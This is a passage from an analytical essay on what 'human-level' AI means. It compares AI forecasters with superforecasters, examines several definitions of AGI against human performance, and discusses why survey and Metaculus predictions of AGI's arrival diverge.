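Good Judgment also says that the superforecasters in ForecastBench worked largely alone and had little chance to revise their forecasts. This is partly right. They could confer for roughly half of the nine days, but on average only about eight of them answered each question. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* says that even a basic client job has at least 16 forecasters, who can revise their forecasts as news arrives. Good Judgment's own teams might therefore have set a higher human benchmark. The Metaculus professionals did work as a group, and the best bots still matched them. The objection applies more strongly to the Cup, because its human entrants compete against each other.

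Another complaint is that many of ForecastBench's market questions are easy to answer from records, such as whether Lionel Messi will score more World Cup goals than Cristiano Ronaldo. Dominus's data support a version of this. For half of the market questions, the price was within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so traders were already almost sure of the answer. Forecasters can't differ much on such questions unless one of them makes a serious mistake, so it's hard to tell a good forecaster from an excellent one. Metaculus asks a wider variety of questions, including some with numerical answers, such as the average price of petrol in a given month. In spring, the bots did better than the professionals on the numerical questions and worse on the rest, but the samples were small. Questions on Metaculus and in the Cup have answers within months, so neither competition tests forecasts years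 ahead.

The last objection is that AI systems copy market prices. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 clearly did. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its instructions, and 26 of its 122 answers matched them exactly. But ForecastBench had shown the superforecasters prices too, and one wrote that a price of 36% was "about right". Dominus calculated that copying the prices shown to entrants would score 70.9 on the Brier Index, and copying the fresher prices from the day forecasts were due would score 72.3. Cassi's system scored 76.6, so it probably adds something of its own. Many other systems don't. ForecastBench's own test models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 when given it, which is less than they would have scored by repeating it.

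To support its case, Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test on the US central bank's interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market and superforecasters beat the market. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports another win over a market, by 0.086 to 0.101 on 16 races, assuming the Democrat won the one still undecided. These results suggest that a well-organised team of superforecasters is a higher bar than the market price. But both tests are narrow. The bank makes only a few decisions a year, and the national mood affects all 16 elections, so a forecaster who judges it correctly can get many of them right at once.

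### Questions without a human score

All of these contests ask how likely something is, but decision-makers often want the answer to a conditional question, such as how likely a recession is if a certain party wins the next election. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. Experts who spoke to the blog's author in November 2026 thought that AI was still behind top superforecasters on these questions, but wouldn't guess how it compared with an average smart person. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 461* reports a reply from Cassi, which says it is confident in its system's conditional forecasts and already sells them. The Forecasting Research Institute is preparing a new test.

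An early sign of this weakness came in 2024, when Karger and colleagues asked models for the probability that two events would both happen, or that one would happen without the other. The best model scored 0.130. The superforecasters hadn't answered these questions, but multiplying their separate forecasts, as if the events were independent, would have scored 0.076.

Causal questions are harder still. If many people are carrying umbrellas tomorrow, it will probably rain, but handing out umbrellas won't make it rain. A forecaster can therefore get a conditional question right and still give bad advice. We also can't score causal forecasts in the ordinary way, because nobody sees what would have happened if, say, the other party had won an election. The institute is trying to get around this with Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one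 thing and play on. We can't say what the human level is on causal questions until such tests exist for people as well as machines.

### An unfinished description

Anyone who claims that AI has reached the human level in forecasting has to say which people they mean, how those people worked, what tools and how much time they had, and which questions they answered. The standard might be, for example, the combined forecast of ten Metaculus professionals who have three days for each question and can talk to one another. On the summer 2026 questions, the best bots were too close to that standard to tell which was better. More questions would reduce this statistical uncertainty, but someone would still have to decide whether to compare the bots with the team or with its best member.

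Machines can outperform the best human forecasters when time and money are limited. The Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost $10,000 or more and take a week, whereas the AI company FutureSearch takes ten minutes and charges a few dollars. De Neufville estimates that a language model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. If both sides had only ten minutes, the machines would probably win easily.

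The human level also depends on whether forecasters may use AI, as the best ones already do for research. Either rule is legitimate. If forecasters may consult the system they are competing with, they can always match it by copying its answer. The system could then beat them only when they changed its forecasts for the worse. If they may not use AI at all, the test measures a way of working that professionals are giving up.

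"Human-level forecasting" is therefore a coherent target, but the description is incomplete without a specific human standard. A system can meet or miss each possible standard, and AI has clearly met some of them. Someone who said in 2024 that AI had reached the human level, meaning the public's median, and someone who denies it now, meaning the level of the best professionals, could both be right.

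Human error affects how high these bars are, but they remain definite. If every person on Earth forecast no better than chance, the human level would be a Brier score of 0.25, and a machine would have to score lower to beat it. But the critics are right that "human-level" leaves out too much. A definition of AGI that relies on it needs to supply the missing details for every task it covers.

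## Definitions of AGI that refer to human performance

In Yampolskiy's story, the company excuses its "human-level" AI for failing to multiply 317 by 913 because most people would fail too. It adds that many people can't work out 13 × 17 or remember what they had for breakfast last Tuesday. To test this excuse, suppose the company releases an update that immediately gives the right answer, 289,421.

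A company might update a machine so that it no longer makes mistakes on a task that most people fail. Under the floor reading, a system is human-level if it does at least as well as people. The machine was therefore human-level both before and after the update, because the minimum score on that task is zero. Under the profile reading, a system must have the same strengths and weaknesses as people, so the update made the machine less human-level, and restoring the mistakes would bring it closer to the target.

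Human weaknesses count most against the profile reading, because a machine with a human profile would have to share them. It would have to be overconfident about elections, neglect base rates and underestimate compound interest. A psychologist might want such a machine to simulate people, but it would be a strange goal for AI as a whole. The critics' charge of self-contradiction is also strongest against this reading. If a general intelligence must predict well and generalise widely, and people do neither, then nothing can be general and share all their failings. On the floor reading, a machine only has to be at least as good as people, so their failings make the standard easier to meet. The machine can exceed that standard by any margin, so it can meet it and also be general, however bad people are.

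A smaller problem with the floor reading is that a low minimum guarantees little, so someone who buys a human-level machine can't assume that it can multiply. The minimum also depends on which tools are allowed and which people the machine is compared with. If paper were allowed, the old machine would fail, because most people who have been to school could then multiply 317 by 913. If the machine were compared with the people Yampolskiy mentions who have memorised 100,000 digits of π, it would fail on the phone number too.

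The philosopher Susan Schneider uses the term "strict AGI" for a target close to the profile reading. According to *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, it means a system whose behaviour on ordinary cognitive tasks is indistinguishable from a normal person's. Schneider remarks that developers would have to weaken some of the abilities of today's chatbots to meet this target. She considers strict AGI the standard view of AGI, but the four definitions below all use the floor reading, which doesn't require it.

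### A well-educated adult

In September 2026 Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* notes that Marcus had helped write a definition, but criticises him for then moving the debate to a list of ten harder requirements from a bet.

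Marcus helped to write the definition in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which requires an AGI to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To make this testable, Hendrycks and colleagues used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a psychological model that groups mental abilities by how people's scores on many tests vary together. They took ten broad abilities from the model and made each worth 10 points out of 100.

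Each broad ability covers narrower ones, tested with tasks adapted from those psychologists give to people. For visual processing, a system might have to say which flat shape folds into a cube. For long-term memory storage, it might have to summarise the end of a story it saw the day before. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks instead of publishing a fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a system with the best tests available at the time, but two graders may reach different scores.

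| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

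The website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave 57% as the latest score in August 2026, although OpenAI had released newer models by then.

GPT-5's total depends on the weights given to the ten abilities. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted for 20 points each, and the other seven abilities shared the remaining 40 equally, it would score 74%. If those three counted for only 5 points each, it would score about 49%. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable. They also warn that a system could score 90% and still be unable to form lasting memories, so they recommend reporting all ten scores. But only a score of 100% counts as AGI, and that requires full marks on every ability, so GPT-5 would have fallen short under any weighting that counted memory storage.

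The human standard is higher than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests, because full marks require mastery of everything in the tests. The sample questions ask for an integral, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the use of a particular pose in ancient sculpture. Many well-educated adults would miss at least one of these, so a typical one would probably score below 100%.

Most of the points are for what a system can already do, but some are for learning. A system must retain new information to earn the 10 points for storing memories. It earns another point for working out an unstated rule for sorting cards when the only feedback is whether each choice was right.

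Hendrycks and colleagues lean towards the profile reading in one respect. They object when a system makes up for a missing human ability with a different one, for example by keeping huge amounts of text in its working memory because it can't store long-term memories. They argue that this takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. If so, a test with tasks lasting several weeks would expose the weakness without anyone having to ask whether the system remembers as people do. If a system passed such a test by unusual means, the floor reading would give no reason to mark it down.

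### Skilled adults

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) replaced the single threshold with a series of levels. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, an "emerging" system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person, a "competent" one does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile of skilled adults, and a "virtuoso" one reaches the 99th. The top level is "superhuman", for a system that outperforms everyone.

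These levels measure performance, and Morris and colleagues treat generality separately. They class AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, as virtuoso but narrow. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, write that a competent AGI must reach the median on most of a wide range of tasks. These need not include physical tasks, but they must include "metacognitive" ones, which Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, describes as thinking about one's own thinking, such as planning and self-evaluation. Todd adds that a 2025 update of Morris and colleagues' paper still rated AI as emerging.

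The reference group in this definition depends on the task. For translation, it is people who can translate, and for bookkeeping, people who can keep books. A good translator may be bad at bookkeeping, so, as with Nilsson's employment test, probably no single person would meet the definition.

Because of the word "most", a system could also qualify while failing completely at a minority of tasks, and the definition doesn't specify which tasks it may fail. Morris and colleagues allow many levels of performance but only two of generality, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticise this, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports, and propose five levels of generality based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied they are.

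Some of the same researchers have since helped write a more detailed plan, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which divides cognition into ten faculties, including attention, metacognition and social cognition. AI systems and a large representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school would do the same tasks, under the same conditions and with the same tools. Each system would receive a percentile for each faculty but no overall score. Burnell and colleagues say good tests don't yet exist for several faculties.

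One of their examples is a system that scores above the human median on all ten faculties, which they describe as matching at least half of the human sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but far fewer than half of the people would be above the median on all ten, so a typical adult wouldn't meet this standard. If the faculties were unrelated, one person in 1,024 would meet it. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, which raises the share. If scores followed bell curves and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, the share would be one person in 11.

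### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, but doesn't specify which humans. The natural comparison is with the people who do each job now. The systems must do the work better than people, so being able to learn it is not enough. The charter doesn't exclude physical work, although many later definitions do. Todd takes the charter to mean that you would rather hire the AI than a person for almost any job, and thought in early 2026 that this was clearly not yet true.

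The economic wording in OpenAI's charter creates another problem, because automating work can reduce its economic value. If AI can translate for almost nothing, firms will spend less on translation, so translation will become a smaller share of economically valuable work and jobs that only people can do will become a larger one. If value were measured by current spending, AI could take over one job after another and still not be doing "most" of the work. OpenAI could avoid this by fixing the list of jobs and their wages at a particular date, but the charter doesn't do so.

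### What an individual person can do

Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, 2026) that AGI already exists. They start from a common informal definition, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do" (quoted by Daily Nous). They look for evidence at three levels: basic literacy and ordinary conversation; expert work, such as winning gold medals at academic olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields; and revolutionary scientific discovery. They don't require the third level, because few people reach it, and they conclude that leading language models have reached the first two.

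In Johnson's account, Chen says current models have general intelligence "insofar as individual humans possess" it, so the conclusion depends on whether humans do. Chen and colleagues assume that they do. They call the opposite view "coherent and philosophically interesting", but set it aside as too disconnected from most discussion of AI. LeCun could therefore accept their whole comparison and conclude that neither people nor models are general. This weakens their case for the word "general", but not their case that models match people, which they could make without that word.

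The phrase "a human" has two meanings in these definitions. If it covers anything that at least one person can do, the tasks include brain surgery and composing operas, and no individual meets the standard. If it means a typical individual, nearly everyone meets the standard, but a model with large gaps in its abilities might too. Chen and colleagues argue that nobody should demand more of a machine than of a person, so they need the second meaning.

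Commenting on the article for Daily Nous, the philosopher Daniel Story pointed out that it defines AGI by what humans can do, but later dismisses the demand for a body as bias in favour of humans. Story argued that a bodiless alien might be very intelligent and still fail the definition if controlling one's movements is a cognitive task. Chen and colleagues could answer that controlling movement isn't a cognitive task, but they would then have to say what makes a task cognitive.

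Tim Maudlin objects to judging intelligence by performance. He argues that an enormous table could in principle list a good reply to everything anyone might type, and that a machine that looked up its replies there would not be intelligent. No such table could exist in practice. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 10^143 possible messages of 100 characters, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Maudlin replies that his point is conceptual, so the table's size is irrelevant. The objection does show that good performance and intelligence are different things. It is weaker as an objection to AGI as a target, because a description of what a system must do can be clear without settling whether to call the system intelligent.

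| Definition | Whose performance sets the level | Which tasks count | Doing or learning | Would a typical adult qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A highly proficient, well-educated adult | Ten mental abilities | Mostly doing | Probably not |
| Morris and colleagues ("competent") | The median skilled adult, task by task | Most of a wide range of non-physical tasks | Both | No |
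| OpenAI | Not stated, presumably workers | Most economically valuable work | Doing | No |
| Chen and colleagues | An individual person | Almost all cognitive tasks | Doing | Yes, by assumption |

An ordinary person would not meet three of these definitions, so those three are compatible with the claim that humans are not general intelligences. This does not make them contradictory, because a target can refer to human performance without any single human reaching it.

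### Feasible, consistent and assessable

Goldfeder and colleagues set three tests for a definition of AGI. Its goal must be feasible, or possible in theory. It must be consistent, so that anything it calls general really is general. It must also be assessable, with a clear way to measure progress. They find that every definition they examine fails at least one test. These are their verdicts on some that refer to human performance:

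| Definition | Verdict | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Not consistent | Human cognition is not general |
| OpenAI's sentence, credited to Morris and colleagues | Not consistent | It covers only work of economic worth |
| OpenAI's sentence, credited to OpenAI | Not assessable | The set of tasks to test keeps growing |
| Morris and colleagues' own wording | Not feasible | Finite resources can't deliver such broad performance |

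Goldfeder and colleagues list OpenAI's definition in two rows, with a different verdict in each. The verdicts are compatible, because Goldfeder and colleagues say that they list only one fault for each definition. But they wrongly credit the definition to Morris and colleagues in one row, perhaps because Morris and colleagues discuss it when they review earlier definitions. Readers could therefore mistake the two rows for rival definitions.

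Goldfeder and colleagues test for feasibility and consistency in a way that no definition of "general" intelligence could pass. They reject a definition that covers every computable task as not feasible, and one that covers anything less as not consistent, because it isn't truly general. These verdicts follow from reading "general" as "universal", so they are of little use for comparing the strengths of different definitions.

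The charge of inconsistency is therefore mostly an objection to the word "general". If Hendrycks and colleagues renamed their target "adult-matching AI", the charge would disappear, but the ten abilities, the tests and the scores would stay the same. Chollet uses "general" in a limited sense and has a separate word for the unlimited one. In a passage quoted by Yampolskiy, he uses "generality" for the range of tasks within human experience and "universality" for any task that anyone could practically tackle in our universe.

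Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate this reply and answer that words matter when they name the goal of a whole field, because a mistaken idea of generality obscures how to build a general system and makes people aim too low. The second point has some merit, since a developer who thinks that people can do everything might never consider tasks beyond human ability, but a target that is too modest can still be coherent.

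Goldfeder and colleagues' claim that Morris and colleagues' goal is not feasible is harder to defend. Suppose the goal covers 10,000 tasks and requires median skill at each. Ten thousand suitable people could already do them all, and their brains would use about 200 kilowatts in total, at about 20 watts each. A machine could likewise combine 10,000 specialist programs, with another program to choose among them. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves recommend combining specialists where a job needs several. Such a system might be expensive or clumsy, but finite resources do not rule it out.

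The objection that OpenAI's goal is not assessable points to a real gap, but it is easy to fill. Instead of trying every job, testers could draw a random sample from a dated list of jobs, as pollsters do with voters, and estimate the share at which the AI does better than humans. Majumdar's requirement to state the tasks and their weights is much the same.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI as a goal with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), the ability to learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do and to learn useful tasks that humans can't do.

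This definition avoids the word "general" but still compares systems with humans. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that tests tied to human performance matter little on the way to superhuman ability. But to establish whether a system exceeds humans at a task, testers have to know how well humans do it and which humans to use for comparison. For chess, the definition doesn't specify whether a system must beat a typical player or Magnus Carlsen, which is much harder.

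The range of tasks is unclear too. The summary of the proposal requires superiority at "anything important that we can do", while the formal definition covers any task humans can do, important or not. Which tasks beyond human ability count depends on their usefulness, which Goldfeder and colleagues admit they haven't defined. They mention economic value and social agreement as possible standards, and leave the choice to others. By their own test, a goal can't be assessed if its set of tasks is unspecified.

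Speed of learning, the proposed measure of SAI, can mislead even though it seems easier to assess, because a system that already plays chess needs no time to learn it. Testers therefore have to find tasks that are new to the system, and to allow for how much it already knows about similar ones, as Chollet's definition does. They also have to choose what standard the system must reach. If one system becomes a good amateur chess player in an hour and never improves, while another takes a month and then beats the world champion, the first learned faster but only the second meets the definition of SAI.

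Chen and colleagues reject learning speed as a measure of intelligence. In a passage quoted by Daily Nous, they argue that a chess master who took ten years to learn is just as good a player as one who took a year. They are right if only current performance matters. A hospital that needs someone to read X-rays today, for example, has no reason to care how long the system took to learn. Learning speed matters more when a problem is new, such as an epidemic that began this year, because a system that needs ten years of practice would be ready too late to help.

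Definitions of AGI based on learning and those based on performance serve different purposes, and one definition can include both. Hendrycks and colleagues' list of abilities does this to a small extent. Adding learning speed to such a list would keep the most useful part of SAI without the claim that SAI makes human comparisons unnecessary.

### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel make a deeper objection in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They think AI is a "strange intelligence" that is far better than people at some things and worse at others. Even within one field, it can combine superhuman insight with mistakes that hardly any person would make. They reject the common picture of intelligence as a ladder, with narrow AI below humans, AGI at about the human level and superintelligence above.

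Chilson and Schwitzgebel give the example of image-recognition programs, which can identify objects correctly under a huge range of conditions but go wrong after tiny changes to a picture that no person would notice. Critics have treated these errors as proof that the programs understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that people have blind spots too. Optical illusions reliably fool us, and nobody takes this as evidence that we lack general intelligence. One absurd mistake would prove that a system is far below us only if all abilities rose and fell together.

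GPT-5's scores fit this description, even within single abilities. In auditory processing, it got full marks for transcribing speech and none for rhythm or musical judgement. A person who transcribes speech perfectly can usually tell which of two notes is higher. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory groups skills that tend to occur together in people, but they may not occur together in machines.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call "human-level intelligence" a "shifting, vague, and arguably unprincipled standard". It shifts because people stop counting an ability as a sign of intelligence once machines have it, as happened with chess. It is vague because nobody knows how to weigh one ability against another. A formula could give a system an intelligence level of 3.56, but an equally plausible formula would give a very different number. It may be unprincipled because humans are only one species among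 many, and apes presumably have general intelligence too, even though they do poorly at some human tasks, such as spelling.

If no scale of intelligence is better than its rivals, no particular point marks the human level. If intelligence were a single quantity, like height on a mountain, a system would have to pass the human level on its way to superintelligence, just as a climber must pass the three-quarter mark on any route to the summit. Chilson and Schwitzgebel answer that intelligence has no well-defined summit and no three-quarter mark.

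### A floor on every ability

The best reply is to keep the comparison with people but give up the single scale. A definition can require a system to do at least as well as a stated group of people on every ability in a list. Each ability is compared separately, so nobody has to decide how much good eyesight makes up for a bad memory.

Suppose three abilities are each scored from 0 to 100, and the chosen group of people scores 60 on each. A definition of AGI could require a system to average at least 60 across the three abilities, or to score at least 60 on each.

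| System | Writing | Vision | Memory | Average | Passes on the average? | Passes the floor on each ability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99 | 90 | 15 | 68 | Yes | No |
| B | 62 | 61 | 63 | 62 | Yes | Yes |
| C | 95 | 58 | 60 | 71 | Yes | No |

System A has a higher average than System B, but it would be useless for any job that depends on remembering what happened last week. If memory counted for half of the average and the other two abilities for a quarter each, A's average would fall to about 55 and it would fail. The floor uses no weights, so its results would not change.

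A floor can show that a system has no serious weakness on the list, but it is a poor guide to which of two systems is more capable overall. System C fails by two points on vision, although most employers would probably prefer it to B. The floor also leaves many pairs unranked. For example, neither A nor the human group is at least as good as the other on everything, so the method ranks neither above the other. Chilson and Schwitzgebel should welcome this result, since it is what they mean by strange intelligence.

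*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) formalises the idea. It sorts tests into families, such as reasoning, memory and social interaction, and takes a system's worst result in each family. A system reaches a given level only if each of these results meets its family's threshold. The percentile profiles proposed by Burnell and colleagues could serve the same purpose if someone chose a minimum percentile for each faculty.

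Setting a floor for every task avoids weighting the tasks, but it still requires a list of them, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that there is any neutral way to divide up tasks. The division can change whether a system passes. If hearing is one item on the list, a system that transcribes speech well can pass despite failing at rhythm, because the score for hearing is an average. If we split hearing into narrower skills, the same system fails. If we keep splitting, the items become as small as a particular kind of altered photograph, and almost any system will fail one of them. Many people would also fail at least one, since few are average or better at everything.

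This difficulty limits the floor reading but doesn't refute it. Whoever writes the definition has to decide how finely to divide the abilities, and can allow a system to fail a small share of the narrow items. Different lists of abilities will give different targets, but each target will be definite. A list can also have a practical justification, such as covering everything an office job involves, without claiming to capture intelligence as such.

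If a definition of AGI requires at least human performance on every ability in a list, a system meets it only once its weakest listed ability reaches that level. AI systems have very uneven abilities, so the first to meet the definition will probably be far better than people at most of the list, and "human-level" would describe only its weakest abilities.

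## How an unclear target affects predictions of when AGI will arrive

Two people who agree about how fast AI is improving can still give very different dates for AGI if they define it differently. In surveys of AI researchers, the predicted dates differ by decades even between two questions that seem to describe the same event.

### Every task and every job

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey from autumn 2023 of 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues. Of these, 1,714 answered a question about when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 774 answered the equivalent question about every occupation. Respondents to both questions were told to consider what would be feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it.

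Each person matched three probabilities with three dates. The researchers fitted a curve to each set of answers and averaged the curves. On the average curves, the chance that machines could beat people at every task reached 50% in 2047, and the chance that they could do every occupation reached 50% in 2116. Since an occupation consists of tasks, machines that beat people at every task should also be able to do every occupation. The second date should therefore be no later than the first, but it was 69 years later.

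*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the gap in the first survey of the series, which covered 352 researchers. The gap remains in the newest round, which researchers answered in December 2024 and which came out in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the figures for that round.

| Survey taken | Even odds of machines beating people at every task | Even odds of every occupation being automatable | Gap in years |
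|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The predicted dates for tasks and occupations have both moved closer, and the gap between them has shrunk in years but grown in relative terms. In 2016 the date for occupations was 2.7 times as far away as the date for tasks, and in 2024 it was about four times as far. The newest figures come from 1,580 people, a response rate of about 10%. They probably under-represent researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less in the venues the survey sampled from.

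Nobody knows what causes the gap, but Grace and colleagues suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, people had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers could be automated, and to name a job that would be among the last to be automated, which may have made full automation seem harder. People may also have considered physical work only when asked about occupations, or assumed that full automation required employers to adopt the machines, despite the instruction to ignore adoption.

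The last explanation is plausible because professional readers have made the same mistake. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) tells decision-makers that the later date "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", although the survey had expressly ruled out that requirement. The Forecasting Research Institute also had to correct an early result from LEAP, its regular survey of AI experts, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. Panellists had guessed what share of the panel would later describe AI progress as rapid, but the institute first reported their answer as the probability of rapid progress.

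A clearer definition would not remove every effect of wording. For the question about tasks, Grace and colleagues gave half the respondents probabilities and asked for years, and gave the other half years and asked for probabilities. The first group's forecasts reached a 50% chance at 17 years and the second group's at 34 years, although both groups had read the same definition.

Predicted dates also depend on who is asked. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes 421 people who entered a forecasting survey run by the AI Digest, a group that follows AI closely. Half of them expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030, twelve years before the researchers' date for the same milestone. The LEAP panel used a definition that seems easier to meet in most respects. According to *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), it requires AI to outdo the top 10% of experts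 at 90% of non-physical work, for up to five times what a person would cost. The panel's median date was nevertheless 2050, later than both of the others. We therefore can't use the differences between these dates to judge how much harder one target is than another.

### Metaculus's two questions

One way to deal with a vague target is to write exact rules for deciding when someone has reached it. Metaculus has done this for two questions about AGI. It now calls the subject of the easier one "weakly general AI", but an early version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, used the full name. A single system had to do four things:

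- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver award in the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest
- score at least 90% on puzzles about which word a pronoun refers to
- reach the 75th percentile of human students in the mathematics part of the SAT, the American college entrance exam
- explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

Many people with degrees would fail the mathematics test, because it requires a score at the 75th percentile and about three-quarters of students score below that. Yet the rules describe all four tests as easy for "a typical college-educated human".

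The harder question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, requires only that at least some humans could pass its tests, but few people, if any, could pass all of them. In its Turing test, judges try to unmask the machine with difficult questions. The system must also assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from instructions. Longterm Wiki reports that it must also average 90% on an exam covering many academic subjects, with at least 75% in each, and solve 90% of a set of programming problems at the first attempt.

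Neither question had resolved when Metaculus listed them in 2026 with these forecasts:

| Question | Median date | Range from 25% to 75% probability |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 |
| General AI | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

Exact rules have not made the forecasts stable. The median forecast for the harder question moved from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025, according to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025).

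The rules can also stop a capable system from qualifying. The early version of the easier question disqualifies any system that has trained on ten or more SAT exams. Today's models learn from a large part of the public internet and have probably seen far more than ten, so a model could answer every mathematics question correctly and still fail. The harder question can only resolve once somebody has organised the Turing test and built the model car. A forecaster who expects AGI next year could reasonably give a later date, because these demonstrations take time and may not interest anyone.

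Resolving the questions still takes some human judgement. If people disagree about whether a system has met the older rules, the question's author picks two experts and the three of them vote. For the harder question, Metaculus staff decide whether a Turing test was well designed.

### The claims of September 2026

At the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, Greg Brockman said that people might later date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and perhaps to this model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that OpenAI did not formally claim AGI in its launch materials. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* reports that Jensen Huang then announced that AGI had arrived, although he had already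 said so in March.

A week after the launch, the AGI Society, a research organisation, examined both claims in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The paper notes that neither executive gave a definition, a test or a threshold, and that the field has no generally accepted test. The society therefore compared Astra with many tests that researchers had proposed, from Turing's game and Nilsson's employment test to ten tasks chosen by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage. Marcus and Brundage would treat success at eight of the ten as strong evidence of generality.

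The comparison was inconclusive. Nobody had tried Astra on some of the abilities these tests cover, and for Turing's game the society could only cite evidence from earlier GPT models. Astra's available scores were very uneven, with 97.6% on the hardest level of a mathematics test and 41.4% on a test of automating office workflows. Its near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 didn't settle the matter either.

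Within days of these claims, OpenAI also announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, and that Astra had checked the proof. Mathematicians know what would count as a solution to that problem, but there was no comparable way to check whether AGI had arrived. The AGI Society adds that an ability in one of a company's systems doesn't count towards another's generality, so the proof is not evidence that Astra could have found it.

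People who choose a definition beforehand can sometimes say when a system meets it. Forrester defined AGI in August 2025 as software that pursues goals across domains by learning skills, collaborating and building its own tools. It expected the first stage between 2026 and 2030, and has now declared that stage reached. But people who share a definition can still disagree. In October 2026 Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22% thought such a system already existed, 24% expected one within two years, and 4% thought it impossible. They may have disagreed about what AI can do, but they could also have applied different standards for "a wide range" and "well-trained".

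This makes some forecasts impossible to score. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ended its October 2026 predictions with "AGI 2027" but did not define AGI. The report grades its own predictions every year, and it graded the previous ten as two hits, five partial hits and three misses. Lee asks how it could grade this one. By Huang's standard, AGI had arrived before Benaich made the prediction, while the LEAP panel's median date under its own definition is 23 years after Benaich's.

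### A long drive to a vague destination

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has defended the vague term "AGI" by comparing it to the destination of a long drive. Someone driving from Madrid to Paris doesn't have to decide whether "Paris" means the airport or the Eiffel Tower until they get close, because the road is the same for most of the journey.

The comparison is a good defence of how researchers used the term "AGI" in its early years. When every AI system was about as narrow as Deep Blue, "build something much more general" was a useful direction under almost any definition. But if the comparison holds, the term is too vague to determine whether AGI has been achieved, and nobody can predict exactly when it will be without a more exact definition. The comparison also doesn't address the objection from Goldfeder and colleagues, who would rather build specialists and so think the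 direction itself is wrong.

Comparing an unclear target to an unknown address in a known city works only if the possible targets are close together compared with the distance still to go. Surveys give some reason to doubt that they are. In 2016, researchers put one version of the target 45 years away and the other 122. The comparison fails if those answers reflected real beliefs about the two targets, but it still holds if the gap came from how people read the questions.

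In *The term AGI is almost useless*, Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy, calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas and says the term was more useful when AGI was further away. AI's abilities are so uneven that it may meet different definitions of AGI years apart.

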